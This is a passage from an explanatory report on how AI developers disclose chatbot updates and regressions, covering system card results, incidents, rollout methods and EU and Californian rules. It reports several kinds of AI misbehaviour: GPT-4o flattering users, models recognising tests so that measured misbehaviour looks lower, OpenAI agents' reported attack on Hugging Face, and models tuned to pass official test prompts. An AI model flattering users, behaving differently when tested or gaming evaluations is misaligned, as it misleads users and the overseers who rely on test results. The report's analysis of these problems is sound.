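In October 2025 users waited 24 days for results like these, but since August 2026 OpenAI has usually published them with the update. Its report on the GPT-6 chat models is dated 7 October, the day the models launched, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has the same date as Terra's release note.

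| Update | Results published | Main comparison | Regressions OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, 3 October 2025 | 24 days later | 15 August version | Slightly more hallucination, slightly worse on extremism |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 6 August 2026 | Same day | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | Gore, sexual content, self-harm in simulated conversations |
| GPT-6 Luna, 29 October 2026 | Same day | 7 October version | Factual errors, health, mental health |
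| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, 17 November 2026 | Same day | GPT-6 Astra | Leaving out known obstacles, resistance to jailbreaks |

The 2025 addendum is the easiest to tie to particular versions, because OpenAI labelled its columns gpt-5-aug-15 and gpt-5-oct-3. The new version did better in 12 of 13 categories of disallowed content. The mental health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926, and the emotional reliance score rose from 0.507 to 0.976. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. With that many questions, the rise in hallucination is probably real, but chance could explain the fall in accuracy. OpenAI did not comment on the decline, and the introduction mentions only improvements.

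OpenAI had built the tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. Such tests are useful for measuring progress on known faults but poor at finding new ones. Suppose an old version fails on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and an update fixes 80 of those failures but introduces 90 others. Total failures rise from 100 to 110, but a test made only from the original 100 shows the failure rate falling from 100% to 20%. To catch the regression, the test must also include prompts that the old version answered well.

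The August 2026 report is more open about declines. OpenAI stated which differences were statistically significant and distinguished the new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna from the July versions that were still running in Work and Codex. It also reported that the new Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than GPT-5.5 Instant in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad answers, but that it saw no increase in undesirable answers on that subject in online experiments with real users. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy.

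The simulation may have exaggerated the problem, or the online experiment may have been too small to show it. OpenAI has estimated that disallowed replies about mental health make up about 0.02% to 0.03% of all replies. A developer would need to grade roughly 390,000 replies from each version to detect a rise from 0.02% to 0.03% with 80% power. ChatGPT has enough traffic for that, but OpenAI gave no sample size with its online result, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is more likely.

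The GPT-6.2 report is a full system card with a change log, which is useful because OpenAI edited some of the card's wording on launch day, according to thezvi. OpenAI disclosed regressions in resistance to jailbreaks and said it had adjusted both models' refusals of high-risk requests in response. Thezvi credited the company with reporting this plainly, but wanted "more curiosity" about why some scores had fallen. Without an explanation, a customer cannot predict which other tasks the same change might have affected.

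OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had, which weakens comparisons between the two. As an invented example, suppose that two versions of a model behave perfectly when they recognise a test, and never mistake ordinary requests for tests. The old version misbehaves in 10% of ordinary cases and recognises 20% of tests, so its measured rate of misbehaviour is 8%. The new version misbehaves in 12% of ordinary cases but recognises 40% of tests, so its measured rate is 7.2%. The published figures would show an improvement although users would see more bad behaviour. OpenAI's finding does not show how far recognition changed its own models' scores.

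### Nine incidents with and without notice

The documented incidents from 2025 and 2026 do not show that developers reverse announced changes sooner than silent ones. We would expect this pattern if announcements helped people find regressions.

| Incident | What users could read at the time | Who was affected | Time to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, April 2025 | Short note with the date and model but no mention of flattery | Users of ChatGPT's default model | 4 days until the rollback began, 5 until it ended |
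| o4-mini snapshot, June 2025 | No release note | Share not published | Less than a week |
| Grok's faulty code, July 2025 | Nothing about the code | Replies by the bot on X | 16 hours |
| Claude routing error, August 2025 | Nothing | 0.8% to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests | 30 days until the first fix |
| Claude's corrupted output, August 2025 | Nothing | Some requests to three models | 8 days |
| GPT-5.2 Extended thinking, January 2026 | Nothing | Users who chose that setting | 25 days |
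| Claude Code's lower default effort, March 2026 | Changelog entry and a dialog box in the app | Users who kept the default | 34 days |
| Claude Code caching bug, March 2026 | Nothing about the bug | Sessions resumed after an hour's pause | 15 days |
| Claude Code length limit, April 2026 | Explanation only after its withdrawal | Claude Code users | 4 days |

Of the changes in the table, the cut to Claude Code's reasoning effort was explained most fully and lasted longest. OpenAI barely announced the GPT-4o update and began reversing it within days. This doesn't show that announcements delay repairs, because the two cases differ in almost everything else. Flattery is easy to recognise in a single screenshot, while shallower reasoning shows up as a gradual increase in poor work. The GPT-4o update also reached hundreds of millions of people within two days, and OpenAI quickly decided that the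 flattery was unacceptable. Anthropic had knowingly accepted some loss of intelligence when it lowered the effort, and it took 34 days to change its mind.

The time to reversal is therefore a poor measure of how quickly anyone detected a fault. Claude Code's users complained soon after the effort change, but the setting stayed in place for a month. OpenAI found the problem with the o4-mini snapshot through automated monitoring, not through any public notice. Anthropic found the effect of the length limit within four days partly because it was already investigating complaints about two other faults.

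Even without these differences, nine incidents would be too few to show whether announcements speed up reversals. Only two of the changes were announced before they were reversed, and there are 36 ways to pick two incidents out of nine. If those two had been the quickest reversals, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in 36. A fair test also has to count the opposite extreme, in which they are the two slowest, so the p-value would be 2/36, or 5.6%. Even the most favourable result possible would fall just short of the usual 5% threshold. The actual result was mixed, with one of the two among the quickest reversals and the other the slowest.

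The table also omits regressions that nobody found. Silent regressions probably go unnoticed more often, since a user who does not know about a change may blame a bad prompt. If so, the silent incidents in the table are the ones that were easiest to notice, and the comparison makes silence look less harmful than it is. The table may also omit announced regressions that a developer fixed before anyone wrote about them.

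A randomised experiment would give better evidence. A developer could recruit independent testers and tell a random half of them the date of an update before they start. If 40% of the uninformed testers and 60% of the informed ones found a known regression within a week, the experiment would need about 94 testers in each group to detect the difference reliably. The developer could reduce that number by using the same testers for several updates and redrawing the groups at random each time. It could also give some of the informed testers a description of the change, which would show whether descriptions help or mislead.

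### Imagined changes and unhelpful notices

People who read that a chatbot has changed may imagine differences, or blame the update for flaws they had previously ignored. Announcements would then lead to more complaints, but not more useful ones. If this happens often enough, it could outweigh the benefit of announcing updates.

Suppose that 20% of a developer's updates cause a regression, and that complaints surge after 80% of those updates and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 updates, 16 would cause a regression and a surge, and 8 harmless ones would also be followed by a surge, so two-thirds of surges would indicate a real regression. If announcements make people imagine problems and the 10% rises to 30%, 24 harmless updates would be followed by a surge, and only 40% of all surges would indicate a real regression.

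That is a large loss, but a surge in complaints after a known update is still slightly better evidence of a regression than a surge when update dates are unknown. In the second case, with the same number of regressions spread over the year, only about 30% of surges would coincide with a regression. Announcements would cancel the advantage of knowing the date only if they triggered complaints after nearly half of all harmless updates.

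Developers can use staggered releases to estimate how often users imagine changes. OpenAI announced GPT-6 on 7 October 2026 but started giving it to free users the next day. Any free user who complained on 7 October that the new model had spoiled their chats was still using the old one. A developer could count such complaints and compare them with those from people who already had the update. The count would be a rough guide, because users who complain before they have the new version may be unusually excitable.

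Testers can also avoid the problem by showing people unlabelled answers from the old and new versions side by side in random order, so that an announcement cannot influence their choice. This works for differences that people can see in a single answer, such as tone, but less well for a fault that appears only after an hour's work. It also does not correct the general preference for flattering answers.

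Announcements of model updates can also be hard to spot among other news. OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes have 19 entries for the first 30 days of October 2026, but only four introduce or change a model. The others cover subjects such as a payment method in Vietnam, a tool for making slide presentations, and virtual clothes fitting. A customer who retested after every entry would do so nearly five times as often as necessary and still miss the GPT-6 Luna update of 29 October, which OpenAI announced elsewhere.

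The most basic limit on announcements is that a developer cannot announce a fault it has not found. Four of the nine incidents (the two Claude server faults, the accidental cut to Extended thinking and the caching bug) were faults of this kind. But several of them resulted from deliberate changes that the developer could have announced. Anthropic meant to start deleting old reasoning from idle Claude Code sessions on 26 March 2026. If it had announced this, a user whose sessions began losing earlier context after a break would have had an obvious possible cause to look into, even though Anthropic did not yet know about the caching bug.

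Such changes are so common that even a complete public log may not show users which one caused a decline. If a developer alters its serving software ten times a day and users can date a decline only to within a week, the log would give them 70 possible causes. Even with access to their own records, Anthropic's engineers did not immediately connect a jump in complaints in August 2025 to a load-balancing change made on the same day.

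## What gradual rollout, version pinning and secrecy cost

When an update rolls out gradually, one user may get it a week before another, so the date in a public log marks only the start. Developers accept this imprecision because a gradual rollout limits how many people a bad update can harm.

### Ways to release an update

Developers combine several methods of release, which put the risk on different people.

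| Method | What it protects | What it can hide | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary release | Most users, from faults that show quickly | Faults too rare or slow to appear in a small group | The small group, usually without knowing it |
| A/B test | Most users, while the developer compares versions | Harm that the chosen measures don't record | Whichever group has the worse version |
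| Soak period | Most users, from faults that take days to appear | Faults that only unusual use reveals | Early users, and everyone waiting for a repair |
| Opt-in testing | People who did not volunteer | Harm to people unlike the volunteers | Volunteers, knowingly |
| Immediate full release | Everyone, from the fault that the update repairs | The update's effect, since no group keeps the old version | All users, if the update is bad |
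| Rollback | Everyone, from further harm | The faulty version, which outsiders can no longer test | Users who liked the update's improvements |

Releasing an update to a small group first limits the harm it can do but also makes that harm harder to detect. When only some users are affected, as with Claude's routing error in 2025, their complaints are mixed in with everyone else's. A developer can solve this by counting complaints separately for each version, but people reading a forum can't, because few complaints identify the version.

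Users' reports also conflict. If a share *p* of users has the new version, the probability that two randomly chosen users have different versions is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 9.5% when *p* is 5% and peaks at 50% when half of users have the update. One person may post a flattering answer while another tries the same question and gets a sensible one, and both reports are accurate. This can mislead developers too. The three Claude Code changes of spring 2026 affected different users on different schedules, and Anthropic wrote that together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

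Releasing features separately from models increases the number of combinations in use. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model for all ChatGPT users in May 2026, but at first only Plus and Pro subscribers on the web got enhanced personalization, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Paid users could also keep the older GPT-5.3 Instant for three months. A subscriber who found ChatGPT too familiar that month could have been reacting to the model, the personalization or both. If the app labelled every answer with its version and copied that label into any feedback, people could sort such reports by version.

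People who opt in to a test at least know what they are trying. In October 2026 OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a model for the life sciences, to approved customers. According to Releasebot, large companies' workspaces started with a two-week preview that was off until an administrator enabled it. But volunteers are not a random sample. A laboratory that tries a new model early probably has staff who can spot its mistakes, so a good result there is weak evidence that the model will work well for less expert customers.

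OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 showed the risk of replacing models all at once. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported that users who received GPT-5 could no longer choose GPT-4o, o3 and other models, and that some complained of broken workflows. The router that chose between GPT-5's fast and reasoning models also failed for part of a day. Sam Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", in a post quoted by Willison (2025), so comparisons with GPT-4o that day partly reflected the router failure. Altman then let Plus subscribers go back to GPT-4o.

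A rollback is also a release to everyone and can introduce new faults, so OpenAI spread its rollback of GPT-4o over about 24 hours. A developer can roll back quickly only if it has kept the old version ready to run.

### Pinning a version, and losing it

A customer who pins their software to a model snapshot keeps the same weights until they choose to switch. The software behaves more consistently, and testers can compare the old and new versions on the same prompts.

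But a company that pins a model version also misses later safety fixes. In October 2025 OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress, and a chatbot pinned to an earlier snapshot would not have had that training. The company's decision to pin would have put its users at risk. A developer can protect such users by adding a filter or router outside the model, but the system then no longer behaves as it did when the company tested it.

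Old versions also take up computing capacity. Suppose one copy of a model fills eight chips and can serve 1,000 people at once. If only 100 people use it, it still fills eight chips, so serving each person takes ten times as much hardware. In August 2025 Altman said that OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 only to Pro subscribers because "it costs a lot of GPUs", according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*.

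In the same post, Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement of GPT-4o. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT six months later with 15 days' notice. That is long enough to save some conversations, but short for a research group to plan and run a careful comparison. OpenAI did not change the API at the time, so programmers had longer.

Some customers keep an old version because the replacement does not meet their needs. OpenAI planned to retire GPT-5.6 Terra from Work and Codex in December 2026, but let workspaces that need processing in the United Arab Emirates keep it for the time being because its successor, GPT-6.1 Terra, does not support processing there. Once most users have left a version, fewer people are likely to notice its faults.

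### How a business can test an update before adopting it

A business can test the replacement while it still uses a pinned version. Chishti and colleagues propose a procedure for this. The business first writes a production contract, which sets out what the model must do in its application. It then builds a test suite that groups prompts by the kind of risk a failure would pose, so that a good average cannot hide a bad result in one group. Finally, a compatibility gate compares each group's results with a threshold and holds back the new version for review if any fall short.

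Their example is an assistant that writes code for company servers. More than 95% of its database functions must pass their tests, all its output in JSON (a format for exchanging data between programs) must follow strict rules, and its code must contain no security violations. If a new version fails, the business can rewrite its prompts, change its workflow or switch to a fallback, then test again.

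To try out the idea, Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models through the web interface, running each prompt three to five times by hand. The database and login code was fairly stable, but the output for JSON tasks varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, and three models returned empty JSON for a prompt that Haiku 3.5 had answered. A program that expects a fixed format would fail on such differences, though a person might work around them.

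These results show that sorting prompts by risk can reveal differences between models. They are weak evidence that a gate would protect a business, because the models mostly had different names and sizes, so a customer would expect them to differ. Chishti and colleagues did not publish pass rates for each group or try a gate on a live product, and they acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition.

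Setting the thresholds is harder than the example suggests. A model that passes 97% of database tests in the long run is good enough for the contract, but it has an 18% chance of scoring 95% or less in 100 runs, and the gate would block it. A model that gets the format right 99.5% of the time has a 39% chance of at least one failure in 100 runs. For rare security faults, the greater danger is passing a faulty model. After five runs without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence, and after 100 clean runs it could still be about 3%.

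A business can use tests to block an update only if it controls when it switches models. If it calls an alias, it gets the new model whether or not the model passes, and can only switch to a fallback afterwards. Even a pinned snapshot can get worse because of a fault in the serving system, as happened with Claude in 2025, so the business has to repeat the tests on a schedule. Each customer pays for its own tests, and a small firm may not be able to afford a suite large enough to detect rare faults.

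### The safety router of September 2025

People who picked GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu had pinned a model in a loose sense. In September 2025 OpenAI began to override that choice. It had announced on 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), that it would "soon" send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected.

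On 27 September a user on X reported that technical data accompanying ChatGPT's replies showed switches to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), published the next day, examined 48 exchanges in which messages without any sign of distress had triggered the switch. The request "Distil that last reply for me" went to the model the tester had selected, but "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", which used the tester's name for the chatbot, went to the safety model.

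The data are good evidence that OpenAI was switching models and that acute distress was not the only trigger. But the exchanges came from one person's tests, so they can't be used to estimate how often harmless messages caused a switch. A single pair of prompts is also not enough to separate the effect of the praise from that of the name or the earlier conversation.

Even a fairly accurate router would switch many harmless conversations to another model, because serious ones are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of close emotional attachment to the chatbot, according to heise online's article *ChatGPT*. If a router caught 90% of a group that size and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, about 88% of the people it flagged would be outside the group.

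Nick Turley confirmed on 28 September that OpenAI had "started testing" the router. In his statement, quoted by Willison (2025), he said it covered "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder noted was broader than the acute distress described in the original announcement. Turley said ChatGPT switched models for one message at a time and would tell users which model was active if they asked. Subscribers objected that they could not turn the routing off or easily see when it happened, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*. Seven weeks earlier, Altman had promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

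Users could not reliably find out which model had answered them by asking ChatGPT. In *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, Diana (2025) complained that GPT-4o's fiction had become emotionally flat. Another user replied by quoting OpenAI's help pages, according to which a model could misidentify itself and the "Used GPT-5" note under a reply was the "source of truth". A third user said that the note was hidden behind a small icon on a computer and missing on a phone. In the forum post *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user reported that the menu still showed GPT-4o when the note showed GPT-5.

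Some users in Diana's thread believed that OpenAI was rerouting messages to save money, and cited GPT-5's lower API price. The evidence for this motive is weak, because a model's price does not show what it costs to run, and reasoning models generally need more computation for each answer.

On 3 October, OpenAI changed the router to send these conversations to the retrained GPT-5 Instant. In December it removed a different kind of switching, which had sent some of the harder questions from free and Go users to reasoning models. Wired found the December change in the release notes, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.

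OpenAI had published its plan for the safety router, but it gave no start date on 2 September, on 28 September or in its release note of 3 October. A researcher who tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT on emotional prompts that September may therefore be unable to tell which answers came from GPT-4o. The change may still have helped people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claims a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of the company's standards, but this figure is for the model it retrained in October, not for the September router.

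### Reasons for withholding details

A developer may fear that details will help attackers. If OpenAI published the exact triggers of its safety router, a user could avoid them and get GPT-4o's answer to a dangerous message. Disclosing the router's start date would not help with this. Secrecy also did not protect the triggers for long, since Lex published an analysis of them a day after the router was discovered. A developer has a much stronger reason for secrecy when it has found a weakness and not yet fixed it.

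Competitors would like to know the reward weights and training data behind an update. They learn far less from being told that the new version agrees with users less often, because they could measure that by using the product. A developer can also explain a failure without revealing enough for competitors to copy its training. In its GPT-4o postmortem, OpenAI disclosed the reward signal based on users' ratings but not the signal's weight.

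Announcing an experiment can bias it, because people who know they have the new version may rate it differently. This is a good reason to hide which version each person has, but a poor one to hide that a test is running. A developer could label answers with meaningless codes, such as B7 and K2, and reveal after the test which version each code stood for. Until then, users could quote the codes in complaints without knowing which version was new. If even a general notice of the test would lead people to look for the change, the developer could publish it after the test.

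Users can miss important notices if developers send too many. But OpenAI learned from its GPT-4o update that changes that seem minor can matter too, so leaving them out doesn't solve the problem. It makes more sense to record every change in a log that people can search by date, and to send notices only about changes likely to affect many people.

Three compromises would meet some of these concerns.

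| Concern | Notice after a delay | Dated entry without technical detail | Confidential access for evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Enough, once the developer has repaired the weakness | Usually enough | Lets evaluators test the filter itself |
| Competitors | Little help, since methods stay valuable | Usually enough | Enough, if evaluators keep the methods secret |
| Biased experiment | Enough, if the test has a fixed end date | May still influence users' ratings | Lets evaluators look for harm during the test |
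| Too many notices | No help | Enough, if users can search the log | No help to ordinary users |

Each compromise has a drawback. If a notice is delayed, outsiders may lose the chance to save answers from the old version. OpenAI published results for its October 2025 update late, but this did less damage because the company had announced the date and purpose at the start. A dated entry can mislead testers, as OpenAI's did in April 2025. Confidential evaluators could look for faults that the developer did not mention, but the public has to trust them. A developer that chooses its evaluators and approves what they publish can suppress a bad result.

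The compromises work better together. A developer can publish the date and the affected component immediately, give evaluators the technical details in confidence, and commit in advance to a date for publishing the results. The main exception is an experiment that a general notice would spoil, in which case the notice can wait until the experiment ends.

### An urgent repair, at once or after a week

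Suppose a chatbot has begun to flatter users in ways that encourage dangerous decisions, and its developer has written a new system prompt to reduce the flattery. The developer can give the prompt to everyone at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or test it on 5% of users for a week first. heise online put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million in October 2025. If 0.15% of them are emotionally attached to the chatbot and therefore at particular risk, that is 1.2 million people. Testing the prompt on 5% of users first would leave 1.14 million of those people with the flattering version for another week.

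The soak could still be worthwhile if the new prompt might also do harm. In an invented example, the flattery does one unit of harm per day across all users. The new prompt prevents 60% of this, but has a 10% chance of a fault that would do *k* units of harm per day if every user had the prompt. After a full release, the developer needs four days to find and remove the fault, as long as Anthropic took to withdraw Claude Code's length limit. A soak catches the fault before full release 70% of the time.

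| | Release at once | Soak for a week with 5% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery harm prevented that week | 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 | 0.05 × 4.2 = 0.21 |
| Expected harm from a fault | 0.1 × 4*k* = 0.4*k* | 0.1 × (0.05 × 7*k* + 0.3 × 4*k*) = 0.155*k* |
| Net benefit | 4.2 − 0.4*k* | 0.21 − 0.155*k* |

Releasing at once is better unless *k* is above about 16, meaning that the fault would do more than 16 times as much harm per day as the flattery. A prompt that only made the chatbot curt would do far less harm than that, but one that stopped it from giving emergency advice might do enough. If the developer wrote the prompt in a hurry and the chance of a fault is 50%, the threshold falls to about 3.

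A developer that judged the soak by users' ratings might also reject a prompt that worked, since people tend to rate flattery highly.

The developer can test the new prompt and still release it the same night, instead of testing for a week or not at all. It can spend an hour or two running the prompt on saved conversations, including some about medical emergencies and suicide, then give it to 1% of users for long enough to catch outright failures before releasing it to everyone. Keeping some users on the old prompt as a control group would expose them to a known harm. Replaying saved messages through both versions provides much of the same evidence without that risk.

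The developer can publish the date and wording of the new prompt as soon as it is live. Attackers would learn nothing useful from an instruction not to flatter users, competitors would learn very little, and there is no experiment that disclosure could bias.

A soak is the better choice for a change that prevents no harm, such as shortening answers to save money. The delay costs the developer some of the savings but does not hurt users, and the expected harm from a fault falls from 0.4*k* to 0.155*k*. Anthropic's promised soak periods would cover changes such as its length limit for Claude Code.

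## Which changes must be disclosed, and which rules are proposed

A developer can publish a new system prompt as soon as it goes live, but usually no law requires this. Laws on general-purpose AI deal mainly with severe dangers and model documentation, so a developer can often comply without telling the public that a chatbot has become more flattering or less accurate.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025, though developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that developers must keep documentation current for companies that build on their models, and show it to regulators on request. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission,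 which alone enforces these rules, will base its enforcement on them. Its powers to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Union's voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply. Developers who follow it update a model's documentation when relevant information changes, including for a new version of the same model, and keep the earlier documentation until ten years after the model's launch. The chapter sets no deadline for an update. Developers give companies that build on the model the parts of the documentation meant for them, and answer their requests for other necessary information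 within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, receives the documents only if it asks for them, and sets its own deadline.

The chapter encourages developers to publish this information but does not require them to, so a regulator could reconstruct a model's history years later from documents that the model's users never saw. The documents might not mention a regression such as increased flattery, because the standard form has no entry for it. The form covers matters such as the model's size, inputs and training.

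The Act sets stricter rules for models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations does so. Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, developers carry out a full risk assessment of such a model before launch. They repeat it if something materially undermines their reasons for judging the risks acceptable. Further training, new tools or more computation per answer could do this. Developers also run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, and monitor the model after launch.

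If the cause is a deliberate change, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing it. The developer should then send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of its confirmation. The public gets a summary only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Serious incidents have separate deadlines. For example, a developer has ten days to report a death after learning that its model was involved, and fifteen days to report serious harm to someone's health.

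### The one-third test

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵. A fine-tune that used 10²² operations, a thousandth of that, would not make the company a provider.

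The law firm Freshfields explains that if a company modifying a model does not know how much compute was used to train the original and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other. Even a company that exceeds the threshold has duties only for its own modification.

The test does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, says that a developer's own changes are always part of the same model's lifecycle. Under this rule, OpenAI could retrain one of its models with any amount of computation without creating a new model, but it would still have to update its documents.

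Computation is a poor measure of how far behaviour has changed. Kadadekar's tests showed that rounding a model's weights, which takes little or no training, can sharply reduce its refusals. The Commission ultimately asks whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the one-third figure as an indication, so it could set that figure aside in an extreme case. The high threshold makes more sense as a way to spare small companies the duties of a model developer than as a way to find regressions.

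### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the operations used for later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

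The report must give the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They can include all this in a system card.

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", so developers must judge for themselves which updates need a report. The catastrophic risks it covers are also far more severe than an ordinary regression. They are dangers, such as help with biological weapons, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

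Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it imposed no duties on updates released in 2026. Amendments made it closely resemble California's law, so what counts as a substantial modification is likely to matter there too. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, which is less than California allows.

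California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Unfair-competition claims can rest on breaches of other laws, so the caption alone does not show whether the suit relies on SB 53. The suit concerns experimental models and their supervision, not an unannounced update to a chatbot.

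### Three changes under the existing rules

Suppose a developer makes three changes to a model large enough to be covered by both the European and Californian rules. It fine-tunes the model in a way that makes it sycophantic, edits the system prompt to make the model chattier, and accidentally sends some requests to the wrong servers.

| Change | Public notice | Report to an authority |
|---|---|---|
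| Sycophantic fine-tune | In California, only if the modification is substantial | In the EU, documentation on request, and a new risk report if the change undermines the old one |
| New system prompt | Probably none | None, unless it materially changes a systemic risk |
| Routing fault | None | None, unless it leads to a reportable incident |

The fine-tune is the most likely of the three to require disclosure, but the disclosure might not help someone find the fault. A developer could publish everything SB 53 requires about the new version without mentioning flattery. OpenAI's October 2026 addendum on GPT-6 Luna went well beyond this minimum by including results on health and factual errors.

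A regulator might argue that mass flattery is a systemic risk in the EU. The Code requires developers to assess "harmful manipulation", but defines the term as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, directed at large populations or important decision-makers. Praising every user's business plan is not obviously strategic. The argument would be stronger if the developer knew that the flattery made people dependent and kept it for that reason.

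These rules are harder to apply to system prompts because they mostly concern models. The EU's safety chapter expressly covers models and not AI systems, but developers must consider the software around a model when they assess its risks. Removing an instruction that stops a model from helping with cyberattacks could therefore require a new assessment, while making the model's tone more conversational would not.

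In August 2025, a routing fault made Claude's answers worse but caused no known reportable harm. Neither EU nor California law required Anthropic to publish its postmortem. If a fault instead sent requests past a safety filter and someone died as a result, EU law would require the developer to report the death once it learned that the model was involved. One death would not necessarily meet California's definition of a critical safety incident.

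### Three proposed triggers

Abraham and Bucknall would replace vague terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification" with three triggers, each with its own duty.

Under a capability trigger, a developer would have to repeat the full safety evaluation when an update shifts benchmark results beyond a set threshold, significantly changes how often the model refuses a fixed set of risky requests, or introduces a new dangerous capability.

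Under a drift trigger, a developer would have to update a model's documentation when the model's answers to a large set of prompts move too far from their earlier distribution. The developer could measure this change with embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) or by counting how often the model follows a required format.

Under a component trigger, a developer would have to log, within a fixed period, any change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, available tools, the limit on computation per answer or the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). This would require no measurement.

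The chattier system prompt would clearly set off the component trigger, as would a deliberate routing change, such as Anthropic's load-balancing change of 29 August 2025. But an accidental fault could not appear in the log until someone found it. The drift trigger might reveal the fault sooner, but probably not while it affected as few requests as Claude's routing fault did at first.

Under the proposal, a developer might not have to disclose the sycophantic fine-tune. Flattery could leave a model's benchmark scores and refusals almost unchanged, and the list of components does not include the model's weights. If the drift was also below its threshold, the developer could retrain the model without telling anyone, even though it would have to log a spelling correction in the system prompt. Adding the weights to the list would close this gap.

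Even if the drift trigger applied, users might not hear about the change, because Abraham and Bucknall connect the trigger to the Code's documentation rules, which do not require publication. To help users, the proposal would also need to require a public entry with the date and a description of what had changed.

### Whether thresholds would work

Abraham and Bucknall call their thresholds illustrative and do not say how large a shift should count or how long the reporting period should be. Choosing these numbers involves deciding which behaviours matter, and they leave that open too.

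Statistics can rule out some thresholds. Suppose a model refuses 90% of risky requests, and a regulator compares its refusals on two random samples of 500. The standard error of the difference is:

√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 500) = 0.019

An unchanged model would set off the trigger about 29% of the time with a threshold of 2 percentage points, and less than 1% of the time with a threshold of 5 points. A threshold of 2 points is therefore too strict for a test of this size. But a fall of 4 points may still be unacceptable, depending on what the model would help people to do.

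A developer could also get around a threshold by splitting a large change into several small ones. If each version is compared only with the one before, five updates that each lower the refusal rate by 4 points would take it from 90% to 70% without crossing a 5-point threshold. If each version is instead compared with the last fully evaluated one, the second update would cross the threshold. GPT-4o's flattery may have built up through a series of small changes.

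Developers could also train a model to do well on the official test prompts while it got worse on others. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, though they accept that neither measure would eliminate the problem. Component triggers are harder to game because they do not depend on a score, but a regulator would need access to the developer's records to find a missing entry.

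Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to object to the cost, the greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. They reply that makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices already have to disclose and re-evaluate certain changes. This comparison shows that such rules can coexist with technical progress, but chatbot developers change their products much more often. Having to log a new prompt within a few days would barely slow an urgent repair, but having to finish a full evaluation before releasing the repair could leave users with a harmful version for weeks. They do not specify whether re-evaluation must come before release.

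### Permission to test

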